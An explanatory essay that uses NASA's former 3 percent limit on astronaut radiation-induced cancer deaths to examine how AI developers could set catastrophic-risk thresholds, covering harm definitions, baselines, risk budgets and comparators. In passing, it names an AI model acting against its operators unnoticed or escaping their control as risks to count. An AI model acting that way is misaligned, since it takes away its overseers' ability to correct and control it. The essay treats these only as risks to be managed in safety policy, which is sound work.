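# Setting acceptable risk thresholds for AI deployment: what NASA's limit on astronaut radiation deaths can and cannot teach

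## NASA's 3 percent limit and the question it raises for AI developers

Until January 2022, NASA limited the radiation an astronaut could receive over a career by capping the risk of death from radiation-induced cancer at 3 percent. It also required mission planners to be confident that the true risk was below the cap, however poorly they understood the effects of radiation in space.

Companies that build advanced AI face a similar decision. Before releasing a model that might contribute to a catastrophe, a company has to decide what probability of catastrophe it will accept and how confident it must be in its estimate. NASA's rule shows one way to state such a judgement in words and numbers. However, NASA wrote its standard only for spaceflight, and the analogy to AI fails in several places.

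### The rule as it stood until 2022

The rule was part of NASA-STD-3001, the agency's standard for crew health. In the July 2014 version, NASA specified that an astronaut's planned career exposure "shall not exceed 3 percent Risk of Exposure-Induced Death (REID)" from cancer "at a 95 percent confidence level". The limit combines a named harm, a number and a required certainty. A 3 percent cap means little unless the harm is named, and without a required certainty, planners can pick whichever estimate suits the mission.

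Risk of exposure-induced death (REID) is the probability that a person will die of a cancer caused by their radiation exposure, perhaps decades after the flight. The US National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), a review that NASA commissioned, explains that at a REID of 3 percent, about 3 astronauts in a group of 100 are likely to die of radiation-induced cancer. REID does not include deaths from cancers that astronauts would have developed without going to space.

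NASA calculates an astronaut's REID with a computer model because no instrument can measure it directly. The model starts from the astronaut's radiation dose and draws on health records of people exposed on Earth, mainly survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Radiation does its damage by depositing energy in the body, but the harm from a given amount of energy varies. The heavy atomic nuclei in cosmic rays injure cells more severely than gamma rays do, and some organs develop cancer more readily than others. Effective dose accounts for both differences. It is calculated by multiplying the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue in each organ by one factor for the type of radiation and another for the organ's sensitivity, then adding the results for the whole body.

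Effective dose is measured in sieverts (Sv), each equal to 1,000 millisieverts (mSv). Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Out of This World* puts the average American's exposure to background radiation at 3 mSv a year. Scientific American's *New Space Radiation Limits Needed for NASA Astronauts, Report Says* gives nearly 200 mSv for a six-month stay on the Moon's surface and well over 1,000 mSv for a return trip to Mars.

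The confidence level is the part of the rule that readers most easily misunderstand, because it is a probability about another probability. NASA had to be 95 percent sure that an astronaut's chance of dying from radiation exposure was below 3 percent. NASA's model contains many quantities that scientists know only roughly, such as how much more harmful a heavy nucleus is than a gamma ray. Analysts therefore vary those inputs across ranges that NASA set by expert judgement, and the model produces a spread of possible REID values for a single mission. The mean estimate is the average of that spread, with each value weighted by how probable the analysts judge it to be. The old rule required an upper percentile, which is a point near the top of the spread, to stay below 3 percent.

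NASA's "95 percent confidence level" could mean either of two percentiles. The National Academies traced the phrase to the 97.5th percentile, the upper end of a range that contains the middle 95 percent of values, which leaves 2.5 percent above it. The appendix to NASA's own standard uses the phrase "95th percentile confidence level", which would leave 5 percent above. An organisation that copies NASA's wording should state which percentile it means.

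Suppose two missions each have a mean risk estimate of 1.5 percent. The first goes to a familiar radiation environment, and its upper percentile is 2.5 percent. The second goes somewhere less well understood, and its upper percentile is 5 percent. The old rule would have allowed the first mission but forbidden the second, because the second's risk was less certain. In practice, according to the National Academies, NASA held astronauts to an "administrative limit" of 1 percent REID to meet the 3 percent standard at the required confidence, which left about two thirds of the nominal allowance as a margin for uncertainty.

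Japan's space agency also uses a 3 percent limit, but applies it to the mean risk estimate. Its lowest career limit, for women aged 27 to 30, is 500 mSv, while NASA's old rule allowed a woman of 30 about 180 mSv. The agencies may use different risk models, so the confidence level may not explain the whole gap, but two organisations can both adopt "3 percent" and permit very different exposures.

NASA also required crews and designers to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when the dose was already below the limit. According to the appendix to the standard, this requirement was partly meant to stop people from treating the limit as an allowance to use up. NASA could also grant a waiver, which is formal permission to exceed the limit in a particular case. When the National Academies reviewed the standard, they knew of no other space agency with such a process.

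### From 4 sieverts to 600 millisieverts

NASA's first long-standing career limit was expressed as a radiation dose. In 1970, a National Academies committee estimated the dose that would double a man's natural chance of cancer between the ages of 35 and 55. NASA employed only male astronauts at the time, typically in their thirties. The committee arrived at 3.82 Sv and rounded it up to 4 Sv, which NASA used as its limit until 1989.

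By then the limit was hard to defend. Later studies of exposed populations had raised the estimated risk per sievert, and women had joined the astronaut corps. *Radiation protection guidelines for space missions*, a paper in the journal *Health Physics*, *Radiation protection guidelines for space missions*

 reported that the 1970 method would have produced a considerably lower limit with the risk estimates then current. NASA asked the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an American advisory body on radiation safety, to think the matter through again.

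In 1989, the NCRP published advice that replaced a limit on dose with a limit of 3 percent on the lifetime excess risk of dying from cancer. The council took this figure from deaths in moderately dangerous occupations. Because women and younger people run a greater risk per sievert, the corresponding dose limits varied with sex and age at first exposure. *History of the development of radiation protection standards for space activities* (1997) gives a range from 1 Sv for women first exposed at 25 to 4 Sv for men first exposed at 55.

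Sources differ on when NASA took up the advice. The National Academies date the 3 percent standard, for both sexes and all ages, to 1995. *A Proposed Change to Astronaut Exposures Limits Is a Giant Leap Backwards* (Cucinotta, Schimmerling and colleagues, 2021) dates NASA's age- and sex-specific limits to 1990. The percentage then stayed the same while the corresponding doses fell. By 2014, NASA's example for a 30-year-old woman on a one-year mission put the dose for a 3 percent risk at 0.44 Sv, before allowing for uncertainty.

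That allowance lowered the permitted doses further. One table in the National Academies' review lists limits from about 180 mSv for a 30-year-old woman to about 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man. The review's text gives 120 mSv for a 35-year-old woman and 400 mSv for a 55-year-old man. The 120 mSv figure does not fit the others. Risk falls with age, so the limit for a 35-year-old woman should have been slightly higher than for a 30-year-old woman. The review's summary also describes 600 mSv as roughly three times the old limit for a 35-year-old woman, which implies about 200 mSv.

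NASA proposed to change the rule at the start of the 2020s. According to the National Academies, NASA's main reason was that the standard covered only low Earth orbit, where the International Space Station flies, while the agency was planning missions to the Moon and Mars. NASA was also concerned that lower dose limits for women shortened their careers in space. In 2021 the National Academies' 18-member committee endorsed the proposal. NASA had not asked the committee to judge the 3 percent figure, so the committee took it as a starting point, but it recommended that NASA commission an independent analysis of whether the figure was still valid.

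Cucinotta, who had developed the cancer model NASA used to derive the new limit, opposed the change along with colleagues. They argued that a dose limit set without accounting for its uncertainties, and open to waivers, amounted to no limit at all. They also say the new limit is based on a median estimate, while NASA and the National Academies both say it is based on the mean.

NASA went ahead and approved Revision B of the standard on 5 January 2022 (NASA, 2022). It requires each astronaut's total career dose from spaceflight to stay below 600 mSv, whatever the astronaut's age or sex. That is about 200 years of average American background radiation. The limit is still based on the 3 percent figure, since 600 mSv is roughly the dose at which the mean REID of a 35-year-old woman, the most susceptible case that NASA considered, reaches 3 percent. But NASA now states the limit as a dose instead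 of a risk, and derives it from the mean instead of an upper percentile.

The 95 percent rule lapsed in January 2022 and is no longer NASA's standard. NASA (2023) kept the 600 mSv limit in Revision C, which was approved in September 2023 and is the version on NASA's standards page. NASA's technical brief for spacecraft designers, *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023), gives the same limit. The old rule is still more instructive for an AI developer because it states the harm, the numerical limit and the required certainty in one sentence, while the new rule leaves most of that to the explanatory notes.

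### The decision an AI developer faces

Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and must decide whether to release it. Most of the harms the model could do are limited, and the company can correct them as they appear. But nobody can repair catastrophic harm, meaning mass death or damage on a comparable scale. The model might supply the expertise someone lacks to make a dangerous pathogen, or help attackers shut down a power grid. It might also act against its operators' instructions in ways they fail to notice or cannot stop.

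Testing and safeguards can make these outcomes less likely but cannot rule them out, so a company that insisted on zero risk would never release a capable model. Any company that does release one has accepted some probability of catastrophe, even if nobody there has written the figure down. It can state how much risk it tolerates so that outsiders can examine the figure, or leave it implicit in a series of release decisions.

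A risk threshold is a stated probability of a specific harm that an organisation commits not to exceed. NASA's 3 percent limit on the risk of exposure-induced death (REID) was one example. An AI developer might cap the probability that releasing a particular model contributes to an event that kills more than a given number of people within a given number of years.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards or stops a release, and developers use it instead of estimating risk directly. One example would be the ability to guide a person with no scientific training through making a known biological weapon.

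Capability thresholds relate to risk thresholds much as radiation dose relates to the risk of exposure-induced death (REID). An evaluator can test what a model can do, just as a dosimeter can record radiation, but no one can observe a probability of catastrophe. NASA, however, derived its 600 mSv dose limit from a risk it had already stated. If a company sets a capability threshold without stating the risk behind it, the public learns when the company will act but not how much danger it has decided to accept.

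To write a risk threshold as complete as NASA's old rule, and to make it usable, a developer has to settle the following matters, in this order:

1. Which harm counts, who might suffer it, and over what period.
2. What number to begin from, usually by way of a comparator, which is a risk that people already tolerate.
3. How far to lower that number for people who have not agreed to the risk. Astronauts volunteer; most of the people whom an AI catastrophe could kill will have had no say in the release.
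4. How far to lower it again because a single event could kill a great many people at once. NASA's figure describes individual risk, the chance that one given person dies, and has no term for the size of a disaster.
5. How certain the developer must be, and in particular whether the limit applies to the mean estimate or to an upper percentile.
6. How to estimate the risk, and what measurable quantity can stand in for it from day to day.
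7. Who sets the limit, and who, if anyone, may grant a waiver.

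## Stating which harm is counted, for whom and over what period

NASA's 3 percent limit covered only deaths from radiation-induced cancer. It applied to each astronaut individually, over all their missions and the rest of their life. An AI developer has to be equally specific about what its own limit measures, and has more choices to make.

### What NASA's 3 percent left out

The limit did not count cancers that astronauts survive. Cucinotta and Durante's *Risk of Radiation Carcinogenesis*, a chapter of NASA's evidence review on astronaut health, puts the risk of developing cancer from X-rays and gamma rays about 60 percent above the risk of dying from it. At that ratio, an astronaut with a 3 percent risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would have had a nearly 5 percent risk of developing one.

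The limit also did not count deaths from other diseases, although the National Academies list cardiovascular disease, cataracts and degeneration of the central nervous system among the long-term effects of radiation. Cucinotta (2014), in *Space Radiation Risks for Astronauts on Multiple International Space Station Missions*, estimated that including deaths from circulatory disease would raise an astronaut's risk of exposure-induced death (REID) by about 40 percent on average. An astronaut at the 3 percent limit for cancer would then have a combined risk of about 4.2 percent from the same dose.

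NASA dealt with some of these harms separately. *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Modeling for Astronauts* explains that the agency's health standard also covers risks other than cancer and sets short-term and yearly limits alongside the career limit. For accidents in flight, NASA estimates the probability of losing a crew. The 3 percent figure was therefore never the total risk of being an astronaut. A developer that sets a threshold only for catastrophes will likewise need other rules for lesser harms.

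### How the REID formula works

NASA calculates REID with a life table, the tool that insurers use to estimate how long people will live. The calculation follows an exposed person year by year. For each year, it multiplies the chance that the person is still alive by the rate at which people of that age die from cancers that the radiation caused. REID is the sum of the results:

**REID = Σ m(a) × S(a), over every age a from the age at exposure onward**

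Here m(a) is the yearly death rate from radiation-induced cancer at age a, which depends on the dose and the age at exposure. S(a) is the probability that the exposed person lives to age a. If 80 percent of exposed people reach 70, and radiation-induced cancer kills 1 in 1,000 of them at that age, then age 70 adds 0.08 percentage points to REID.

The survival term comes from multiplying together the chances of surviving each earlier year. If M(u) is the ordinary death rate from all causes at age u, the probability of dying during that year is:

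**q(u) = [M(u) + m(u)] ÷ [1 + ½(M(u) + m(u))]**

The denominator converts a death rate into a probability, allowing for people who die partway through the year. S(a) is the product of 1 − q(u) over all ages from exposure up to the year before a. M(u) includes every cause of death, so the formula accounts for people who die of something else first. Someone who dies in a road accident at 50, for example, cannot die of a radiation-induced cancer at 70.

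A simpler measure, excess lifetime risk, is the chance of dying from cancer with the exposure minus the chance without it. Cucinotta and Durante report that REID is generally 10 to 20 percent higher than excess lifetime risk. Judging from the formulas, this is because some of the people whom radiation kills would otherwise have died of another cancer later, and only excess lifetime risk subtracts those later deaths.

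If 1,000 astronauts receive the same exposure and 30 of them die of radiation-induced cancer, REID is 3 percent. If 4 of those 30 would otherwise have died of another cancer in old age, the exposure has added only 26 cancer deaths to the group's total. Excess lifetime risk is therefore 2.6 percent, and REID is about 15 percent higher.

REID counts every death equally, regardless of how many years of life are lost. For exposures at the 3 percent limit, Cucinotta and Durante estimate that women exposed at 25 who die of the resulting cancer lose an average of 15.9 years of life, compared with 12.2 years for those exposed at 55.

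### Which harms count as catastrophic

AI developers have not agreed on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the safety policies of the industry body's six members at the time: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found no standard quantitative definition across developers, though their policies generally focus on severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

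Governments also define catastrophe differently. According to the Forum, the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The US emergency agency FEMA refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption, without giving a figure.

A numerical line is easier to check, but it can miss serious harm. If a model helped attackers carry out ten attacks that each killed 200 people, 2,000 people would die without any event crossing the British line. A developer therefore has to say whether it adds linked events together. It also has to say whether financial damage alone can cross the line, since a threshold that covers only deaths would miss a cyberattack that disabled a banking system without killing anyone.

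The definition should also cover harms from uses the developer did not intend. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers must consider foreseeable misuse, but find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A company that estimated risk only from intended uses would leave out most of the biological and cyber attacks that its safety policy is supposed to prevent.

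A threshold should also state whose risk it describes. NASA's limit applied to one identifiable person, who wore a dosimeter. An AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used the model, and the same danger can look large or tiny depending on how the developer expresses it. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people, chosen at random from a world population of 8 billion. The chance that the release kills any given person is then 1 in 8 billion, and a company that published only that figure would make the release look almost perfectly safe. For catastrophic harm, the threshold should therefore state both the probability of the event and its size.

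### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Some harms that worry AI developers could happen without AI. For example, people can already attempt to make biological weapons using textbooks, search engines and older models. Absolute risk is the total probability of a biological attack once the new model is available. Marginal risk is the increase in that probability over a chosen baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a release meets the risk threshold.

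Say the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people was 0.20 percent in 2023. Models released since then have raised it to 0.50 percent, and a new model would raise it to 0.55 percent. These figures are purely illustrative. If the developer's limit is 0.10 percent, the result depends on the measure:

| Measure | Yearly risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---:|---|
| Absolute risk with the new model | 0.55% | No |
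| Increase over the 2023 baseline | 0.35% | No |
| Increase over today's baseline | 0.05% | Yes |

The absolute measure works poorly here because the risk would exceed the limit even if the company never released the model. It works better for dangers that could not exist without advanced AI, such as a model escaping its operators' control. If no such models existed, that risk would be zero, so the absolute risk equals the increase over a world without advanced AI.

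For misuse, the main dispute is over whether the baseline should move. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline gives a clear benchmark but could hold back a careful developer while less careful rivals go ahead. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. With a fixed baseline, the company in the example above would have to count an increase of 0.30 percentage points that existing models had already caused.

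A moving baseline has a more serious flaw, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Each new model adds a little risk, passes the test and becomes part of the baseline for the next. If 20 models each raised the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points, every one would meet a limit of 0.10, but together they would raise the yearly risk by one percentage point. The equivalent for astronauts would be resetting their recorded radiation exposure to zero before every flight.

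In mid-2025, most of the Forum's members made some allowance for what was already available:

- Meta asked whether a model enabled "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other advanced models.
- Microsoft and Amazon also looked at the help a model gave beyond existing tools. Microsoft's comparison included models that anyone can download.
- Google could adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm.
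- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It had to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep stronger safeguards than the rival.
- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before safeguards. It could reconsider the safeguards it required if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent measures.

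One compromise is to fix the baseline at a past date but count only the risk that the company's own models have added since. This doesn't settle how to count harms that more than one model could have enabled. If two companies release equally capable models and an attacker uses one of them, each company can report a marginal risk of zero on the grounds that the attacker would have succeeded with the other's model, even though the attack would have been impossible if neither model had been released.

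REID avoids a similar problem by counting a death that radiation caused even if the person would later have died of another cancer. A developer could likewise count any catastrophe to which its model materially contributed, even if a rival's model could have done the same.

### Per release, per year or per company

NASA's limit applied to a whole career. Cucinotta and Durante explain that when the risks are small, an astronaut's total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from each mission. Each mission's risk is found by multiplying the dose by the risk per unit of dose for the astronaut's age and sex. Each flight therefore leaves less of the allowance for later ones.

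A limit on each mission would not cap an astronaut's total risk. Cucinotta projected that missions of a year or less on the International Space Station would stay within NASA's limit for likely crews. But when the sun is least active and more cosmic rays get through, the upper estimate of REID passed 3 percent after a total of 18 months for women and 24 months for men. Under a 3 percent limit per mission, an astronaut could have flown repeated year-long missions, each within the limit, while their total risk kept rising.

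AI developers who set a threshold for each release face the same problem. If each release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over n releases is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Any fixed tolerance per release, however strict, adds up to a large risk over enough releases. A tolerance of 0.1 percent allows a total risk of about 2.0 percent over 20 releases, and about 11.3 percent if six developers each make 20 releases on the same terms. The total passes 50 percent after 693 releases.

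A developer can also work backwards from a risk budget, which is a total probability to be shared among releases. For a total budget B, the equal share for each of n releases is 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n). The results for a total of 3 percent are below, alongside the totals that a tolerance of 0.1 percent would produce:

| Releases | Tolerated risk per release | Total risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20, by one developer | 0.1% | 2.0% |
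| 120, by six developers | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| 20, by one developer | 0.15% | 3% |
| 120, by six developers | 0.025% | 3% |

NASA's 3 percent limit appears here only to show the arithmetic. Nothing about it makes it a suitable limit for events that could kill thousands of people.

The shares need not be equal. If a company expects its later models to be more dangerous, it could save most of the budget for them.

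All these totals assume that the risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one release does not change the chance of one from another. But models from the same company often share training methods and safeguards, so one flaw could affect them all. Failures would then tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe but makes several more likely. Whether or not the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, which is 2 percent for 20 releases at 0.1 percent each. Dividing the budget by the number of releases is therefore a safe rule, provided the individual estimates are right.

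An error shared by all the estimates would distort the total more. If the true risk were 1 percent per release instead of 0.1 percent, the total over 20 releases would be about 18 percent. Cucinotta allowed for such errors in his projections for astronauts. Each run of his simulation used one value for each uncertain quantity, such as the harmfulness of heavy nuclei, and kept it for every mission in a career, because an error about radiation biology would affect every mission.

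A company's risk budget differs from an astronaut's career limit in two ways. An astronaut eventually stops flying, but a company may keep releasing models indefinitely, so its budget needs an end date. An astronaut also cannot undo a radiation dose, whereas a company can remove some of the remaining risk by withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Replacing an old model with a safer one might therefore free up part of the budget, but only if nobody can still run the old one.

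### Why a shared total is hard to keep

NASA could add up an astronaut's exposure because it kept a single record for each person in a single unit of dose. The Frontier Model Forum describes no equivalent total across AI companies, and its survey suggests why keeping one would be hard. Each company writes a policy for its own models, using its own definition of severe harm and its own baseline. Most estimates of extreme AI risk are also qualitative, so nobody can add one company's "moderate" risk to another's "high" risk and compare the sum with a budget.

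Even if every company produced a number, someone would have to divide the budget among competitors. Equal shares would favour companies that release few models. Basing shares on past releases would reward the companies that had already taken the most risk. New companies would also need a share, and a developer that ignored the scheme could use up the other companies' shares.

The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those already used across the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That would discourage companies from undercutting one another, but it would not limit the total risk. If six companies had identical safeguards and a risk of 0.1 percent per release, their combined risk would still reach 11.3 percent after 20 releases each.

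### How a vague threshold can be met on paper

A company might promise to keep "the risk of catastrophe below 0.1 percent". If its estimate exceeds that limit, it could comply without making the model safer. It could count only events with more than 10,000 deaths as catastrophes, or compare the model with a rival's latest release instead of with the tools available in 2023. If the limit applies to each release, the company could split one large upgrade into five smaller ones, each with its own allowance.

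The company could also shorten the period. A model might teach someone to make a pathogen that they use three years later, and an estimate covering only the first year after release would miss the attack. REID runs to the end of an astronaut's life because cancers can take decades to appear. *Considering clonal hematopoiesis of indeterminate potential in space radiation risk analysis*, a study of cancer and heart disease risks on a Mars mission, also broke the lifetime figure into ten-year intervals so that crews and their doctors could see when the danger was likely to arise. A developer could likewise publish the risk for each year after release as well as the total.

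A more complete promise might read: "Each model we release will have at most a 0.1 percent probability of materially contributing, within ten years, to an event that kills more than 1,000 people. We will count such an event even if another company's model could have made the same contribution. The combined probability for all our releases between 2027 and 2036 will not exceed 1 percent." The figures are placeholders, but an outsider could tell from this wording what the company had counted and when it had reached its limit.

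## Choosing the number by comparison with risks already tolerated

Once a developer has said which harm it is counting, it has to choose a number, and it cannot calculate that number. Cucinotta and Durante write that acceptable risk "must be guided by societal or ethical norms". NASA's advisers looked for a risk that society already tolerated and set the astronauts' limit near it.

Cucinotta and Durante list five options for astronaut radiation limits. NASA could set no limit, match the death rate in less safe occupations, match the cancer rate in the general population, allow the dose that doubles natural cancer risk over 20 years, or adopt the limits for radiation workers on the ground. NASA has since added a comparison with smoking and other unhealthy habits.

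### Deaths in less safe occupations

When the NCRP proposed the 3 percent limit in 1989, it could compare astronauts with two groups of workers. One group was people who worked with radiation on Earth, in nuclear plants, hospitals and industrial radiography, who could receive up to 50 mSv a year. Over a 50-year career, that would add up to 2.5 Sv, which according to the National Academies corresponded to a 5 percent risk of dying from a resulting cancer.

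The NCRP's other comparison was with fatal accidents at work. It sorted occupations into safe, less safe and most hazardous. In the less safe group, which included farming and construction, workers had a 2 to 5 percent lifetime risk of dying in an accident at work. The council decided against using the most hazardous group because astronauts face many dangers besides radiation, and it did not think the risk from radiation alone should match the whole risk of the deadliest jobs. It thought a comparison with the less safe occupations, at "about three percent", was the most reasonable.

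The figure was a judgement within a range, and the range itself depended on the data. Cucinotta and Durante reproduce death rates from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation, and convert them into the risk of dying at work over a 40-year career:

| Industry | 1977 | 1987 | 2002 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mining | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Construction | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Agriculture | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
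| Transportation | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| All industries | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

None of these figures reaches 3 percent, even in 1977. Career length may explain part of the gap. Over the 50-year career that the NCRP assumed for radiation workers, the 1977 death rates give a lifetime risk of 2.7 to 3.2 percent in mining, construction and agriculture. The 1987 rates, which were closer to the date of the NCRP's advice, give about 1.8 to 2.5 percent. So the limit may already have been generous when the NCRP proposed it.

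An AI developer could use the same method to limit the danger to its own staff, but they are a tiny share of the people a catastrophe could kill. The method fails for everyone else. In 2002, accidents killed 2.9 of every 10,000 American miners. If AI exposed all 8 billion people to that yearly risk, the expected toll would be about 2.3 million deaths a year. Society tolerates the miners' risk partly because few people face it and they are paid to, and regulators usually set much lower limits on risks to the public than on risks to workers.

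### How the comparison decayed while the number stayed

The less safe industries kept getting safer. Between 1977 and 2002, the lifetime risk of dying at work fell by about half in mining and by more than half in construction and agriculture. A limit that tracked these industries would have fallen to roughly 1 percent.

In 2000 the NCRP accepted that the comparison no longer worked and dropped it, but kept the 3 percent limit, which it endorsed again in 2014. Cucinotta and Durante report that reviewers had by then turned to the career limits of radiation workers on the ground. They also describe a widely held view that the social and scientific benefits of spaceflight continued to justify 3 percent for missions in low Earth orbit.

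One of Cucinotta and Durante's two objections to the occupational comparison is that it would now be "very restrictive" for the International Space Station. NASA's current limit of 600 mSv corresponds to a mean risk of 3 percent, so a 1 percent limit would allow roughly 200 mSv. A six-month stay on the station delivers about 100 mSv, so an astronaut would reach that limit after about two stays. This is a serious practical objection for an agency that has to staff a station, but it doesn't show that the comparison was wrong. An organisation that drops a comparator because the result has become inconvenient was never really using it to set the limit.

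Their other objection is stronger. A fatal accident at work usually takes more years of life from its victim than a radiation-induced cancer does, so the same percentage risk of each is not equivalent.

The National Academies reviewed the standard in 2021 and noted that 3 percent exceeded the risk in mining and construction. They put the risk of fatal injury in hazardous occupations at less than a tenth of the astronauts' limit, but warned that the two were not directly comparable. The gap appears smaller in the 2002 figures, where a miner's lifetime risk is 1.2 percent, or 40 percent of the limit. Either way, the limit no longer matched the occupational risks originally used to justify it, which is why the committee wanted NASA to re-examine it.

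A developer can guard against this by writing the comparator into the rule. It could promise "no more than one tenth of the risk from a named source, recalculated every two years" rather than only "no more than 0.1 percent". If the comparator became safer, the limit would fall with it unless the developer publicly changed the rule. The developer would also need to say what happens if the comparator becomes more dangerous, and the simplest answer is that the limit can go down but not up.

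### No limit at all

In 1967 the National Academies advised NASA on radiation without recommending a permissible dose. They were concerned that a limit might jeopardise a mission, so they estimated the effects of various doses and left the decision to NASA. Cucinotta and Durante reject unlimited risk in one sentence, saying that NASA's managers, astronauts' families and taxpayers would not accept it.

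This approach gives an AI developer no number, and a company follows it by default until it adopts a limit. A company that publishes careful risk estimates without saying which estimate would stop a release has done what the 1967 advisers did. Outsiders can use the estimates to argue that the risk is too high, but they cannot show that the company has broken a commitment, because it has not made one.

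### Natural rates of cancer and catastrophe

Cucinotta and Durante object to comparing astronauts' added cancer risk with the natural rate of cancer death, which is so high that a few extra percentage points can look modest. They object that the comparison treats unlike deaths as equal. Most cancer deaths in the general population occur after age 70, while a radiation-induced cancer can kill an astronaut much earlier.

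The doubling dose behind NASA's old 4 Sv limit was a narrower version of the same idea. Counting only natural cancers between the ages of 35 and 55 made the comparison fairer, because both sets of deaths fell within a working life. But it left out radiation-induced cancers that appeared after those 20 years.

The 1970 committee had called its figure a reference risk, not a limit, and said NASA might accept more risk for a planetary mission and less for a space station. NASA nevertheless treated the figure as a fixed limit for every mission. If an AI company publishes an "illustrative" threshold, its staff could easily come to treat it as settled policy.

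The AI equivalent of a natural cancer rate would be the rate of catastrophes that happen without AI. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that natural pandemics killing more than a million people had a 1 percent chance of occurring each year. A developer that matched the natural rate would allow itself another 1 percent a year. Over 20 years, the natural risk and the added risk from AI would each be about 18 percent, and few people would regard that as a safety limit for AI.

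The result also depends on how the developer defines a catastrophe. Earthquakes, storms and epidemics that kill more than 1,000 people are common, so a developer that matched their natural rate could cause such disasters regularly and stay within its limit. No recorded event has killed most of humanity, so a developer that defined a catastrophe that way would have no observed natural rate to match.

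The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses background risk more cautiously. Under its safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death or fatal cancer that people living nearby already face. In the pandemic example, an AI developer that borrowed this fraction would allow itself to add a risk of 0.001 percent a year, or 1 in 100,000. That is a usable starting point where a background rate exists, but the limit depends mostly on the fraction, and the developer would still have to explain why it should be a thousandth and not a tenth.

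### Limits for radiation workers

Limits for workers on the ground are an obvious comparison for astronauts, because the hazard is similar and regulators have already debated the number. The NCRP advises that a worker's lifetime dose in millisieverts should not exceed ten times their age, which allows 600 mSv by age 60. Cucinotta and Durante report an NCRP estimate that workers who reached their limits would have a lifetime risk of about 3 percent, which gave the astronauts' limit a second justification after the first had failed.

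However, very few ground workers get near their limit. Cucinotta and Durante put their average exposure at 1 to 2 mSv a year, against an annual limit of 50 mSv. Someone who received 2 mSv a year for 40 years would accumulate 80 mSv. At the commonly used rate of about 5 percent per sievert, that is a risk of 0.4 percent. The risk society actually tolerates for these workers is therefore several times lower than their limit permits, whereas an astronaut on a long mission may receive most of the dose allowed. The estimates for ground workers are also more certain, because these workers mostly encounter X-rays and gamma rays, while researchers have no human data on cancers caused by the heavy nuclei in space.

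Well-run organisations may never come close to their industry's legal limit. If so, a newcomer that borrows the limit and treats it as a target will run far more risk than the industry it claims to be copying.

AI has no older, better-understood version of the same hazard to compare against, as spaceflight has in radiation work on the ground. The closest comparisons are other technologies whose failures can kill bystanders, such as nuclear power and aviation.

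### What other space agencies allow

The European, Canadian and Russian space agencies limit every astronaut's career exposure to 1 Sv, regardless of age or sex. The National Academies equate that dose with a 5 percent risk of dying from cancer. International and American advisers aim to keep workers on the ground within about the same lifetime dose.

The gap between 5 percent and NASA's 3 percent comes mainly from how much risk each agency accepts. Dividing 3 percent by 0.6 Sv gives 5 percent per sievert, the same rate that links 1 Sv with 5 percent, so the agencies appear to largely agree about what radiation does to the body. Under the present limits, a European astronaut may receive 400 mSv more over a career than an American crewmate on the same station.

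The agencies do not all count the same harms, either. Russia's model adds the risk of other diseases to the risk of cancer, and the Russian agency also calculates years of life lost. A task group of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) has been working on a framework that all the agencies could share.

For an AI developer, this comparison would yield a limit between 3 and 5 percent, depending on the agency. Neither figure is remotely suitable for a risk of mass death. Agencies that fly together and measure the hazard in the same units still disagree by two thirds, so AI companies that each choose their own risk for comparison are likely to disagree by much more.

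### Smoking and other lifestyle risks

NASA's December 2023 technical brief gives another reason for the limit. NASA set the 600 mSv dose and the 3 percent mean risk so that radiation would not give astronauts a greater cancer risk than people face from smoking, lack of exercise or an unhealthy diet.

Comparing the number with the risk from smoking makes it easier to picture, but is a weak argument for choosing it. Smoking is common, yet health authorities spend heavily to reduce it, so its death toll can't be treated as a level of risk that society has approved. Smokers also choose the habit and can try to quit, so the fact that people smoke is not enough to justify an employer exposing its staff to a comparable danger.

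The comparison also came late. NASA and its advisers have at various times defended the 3 percent limit by pointing to accidents in farming and construction, the limits for radiation workers, the benefits of spaceflight and unhealthy habits. Each argument may have some merit, but when a number stays the same while its justifications are replaced, it is reasonable to suspect that people are now choosing the justification to fit the number.

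Setting a limit for AI by comparison with lifestyle risks would permit an enormous risk. If everyone on Earth had a 3 percent chance of dying from a technology, that would mean 240 million expected deaths. The comparison is also misleading because people can choose not to smoke but cannot opt out of an engineered pandemic.

### The chance of losing a crew

NASA also sets a limit for loss of crew, which resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than cancer does. *Commercial Crew Providers Believe They Now Meet NASA Safety Requirements* explains that loss of crew means the death or permanent disability of at least one person aboard a spacecraft during a mission. The cause is usually a sudden accident that can kill everyone at once, and NASA has to judge the probability of such a loss before launch.

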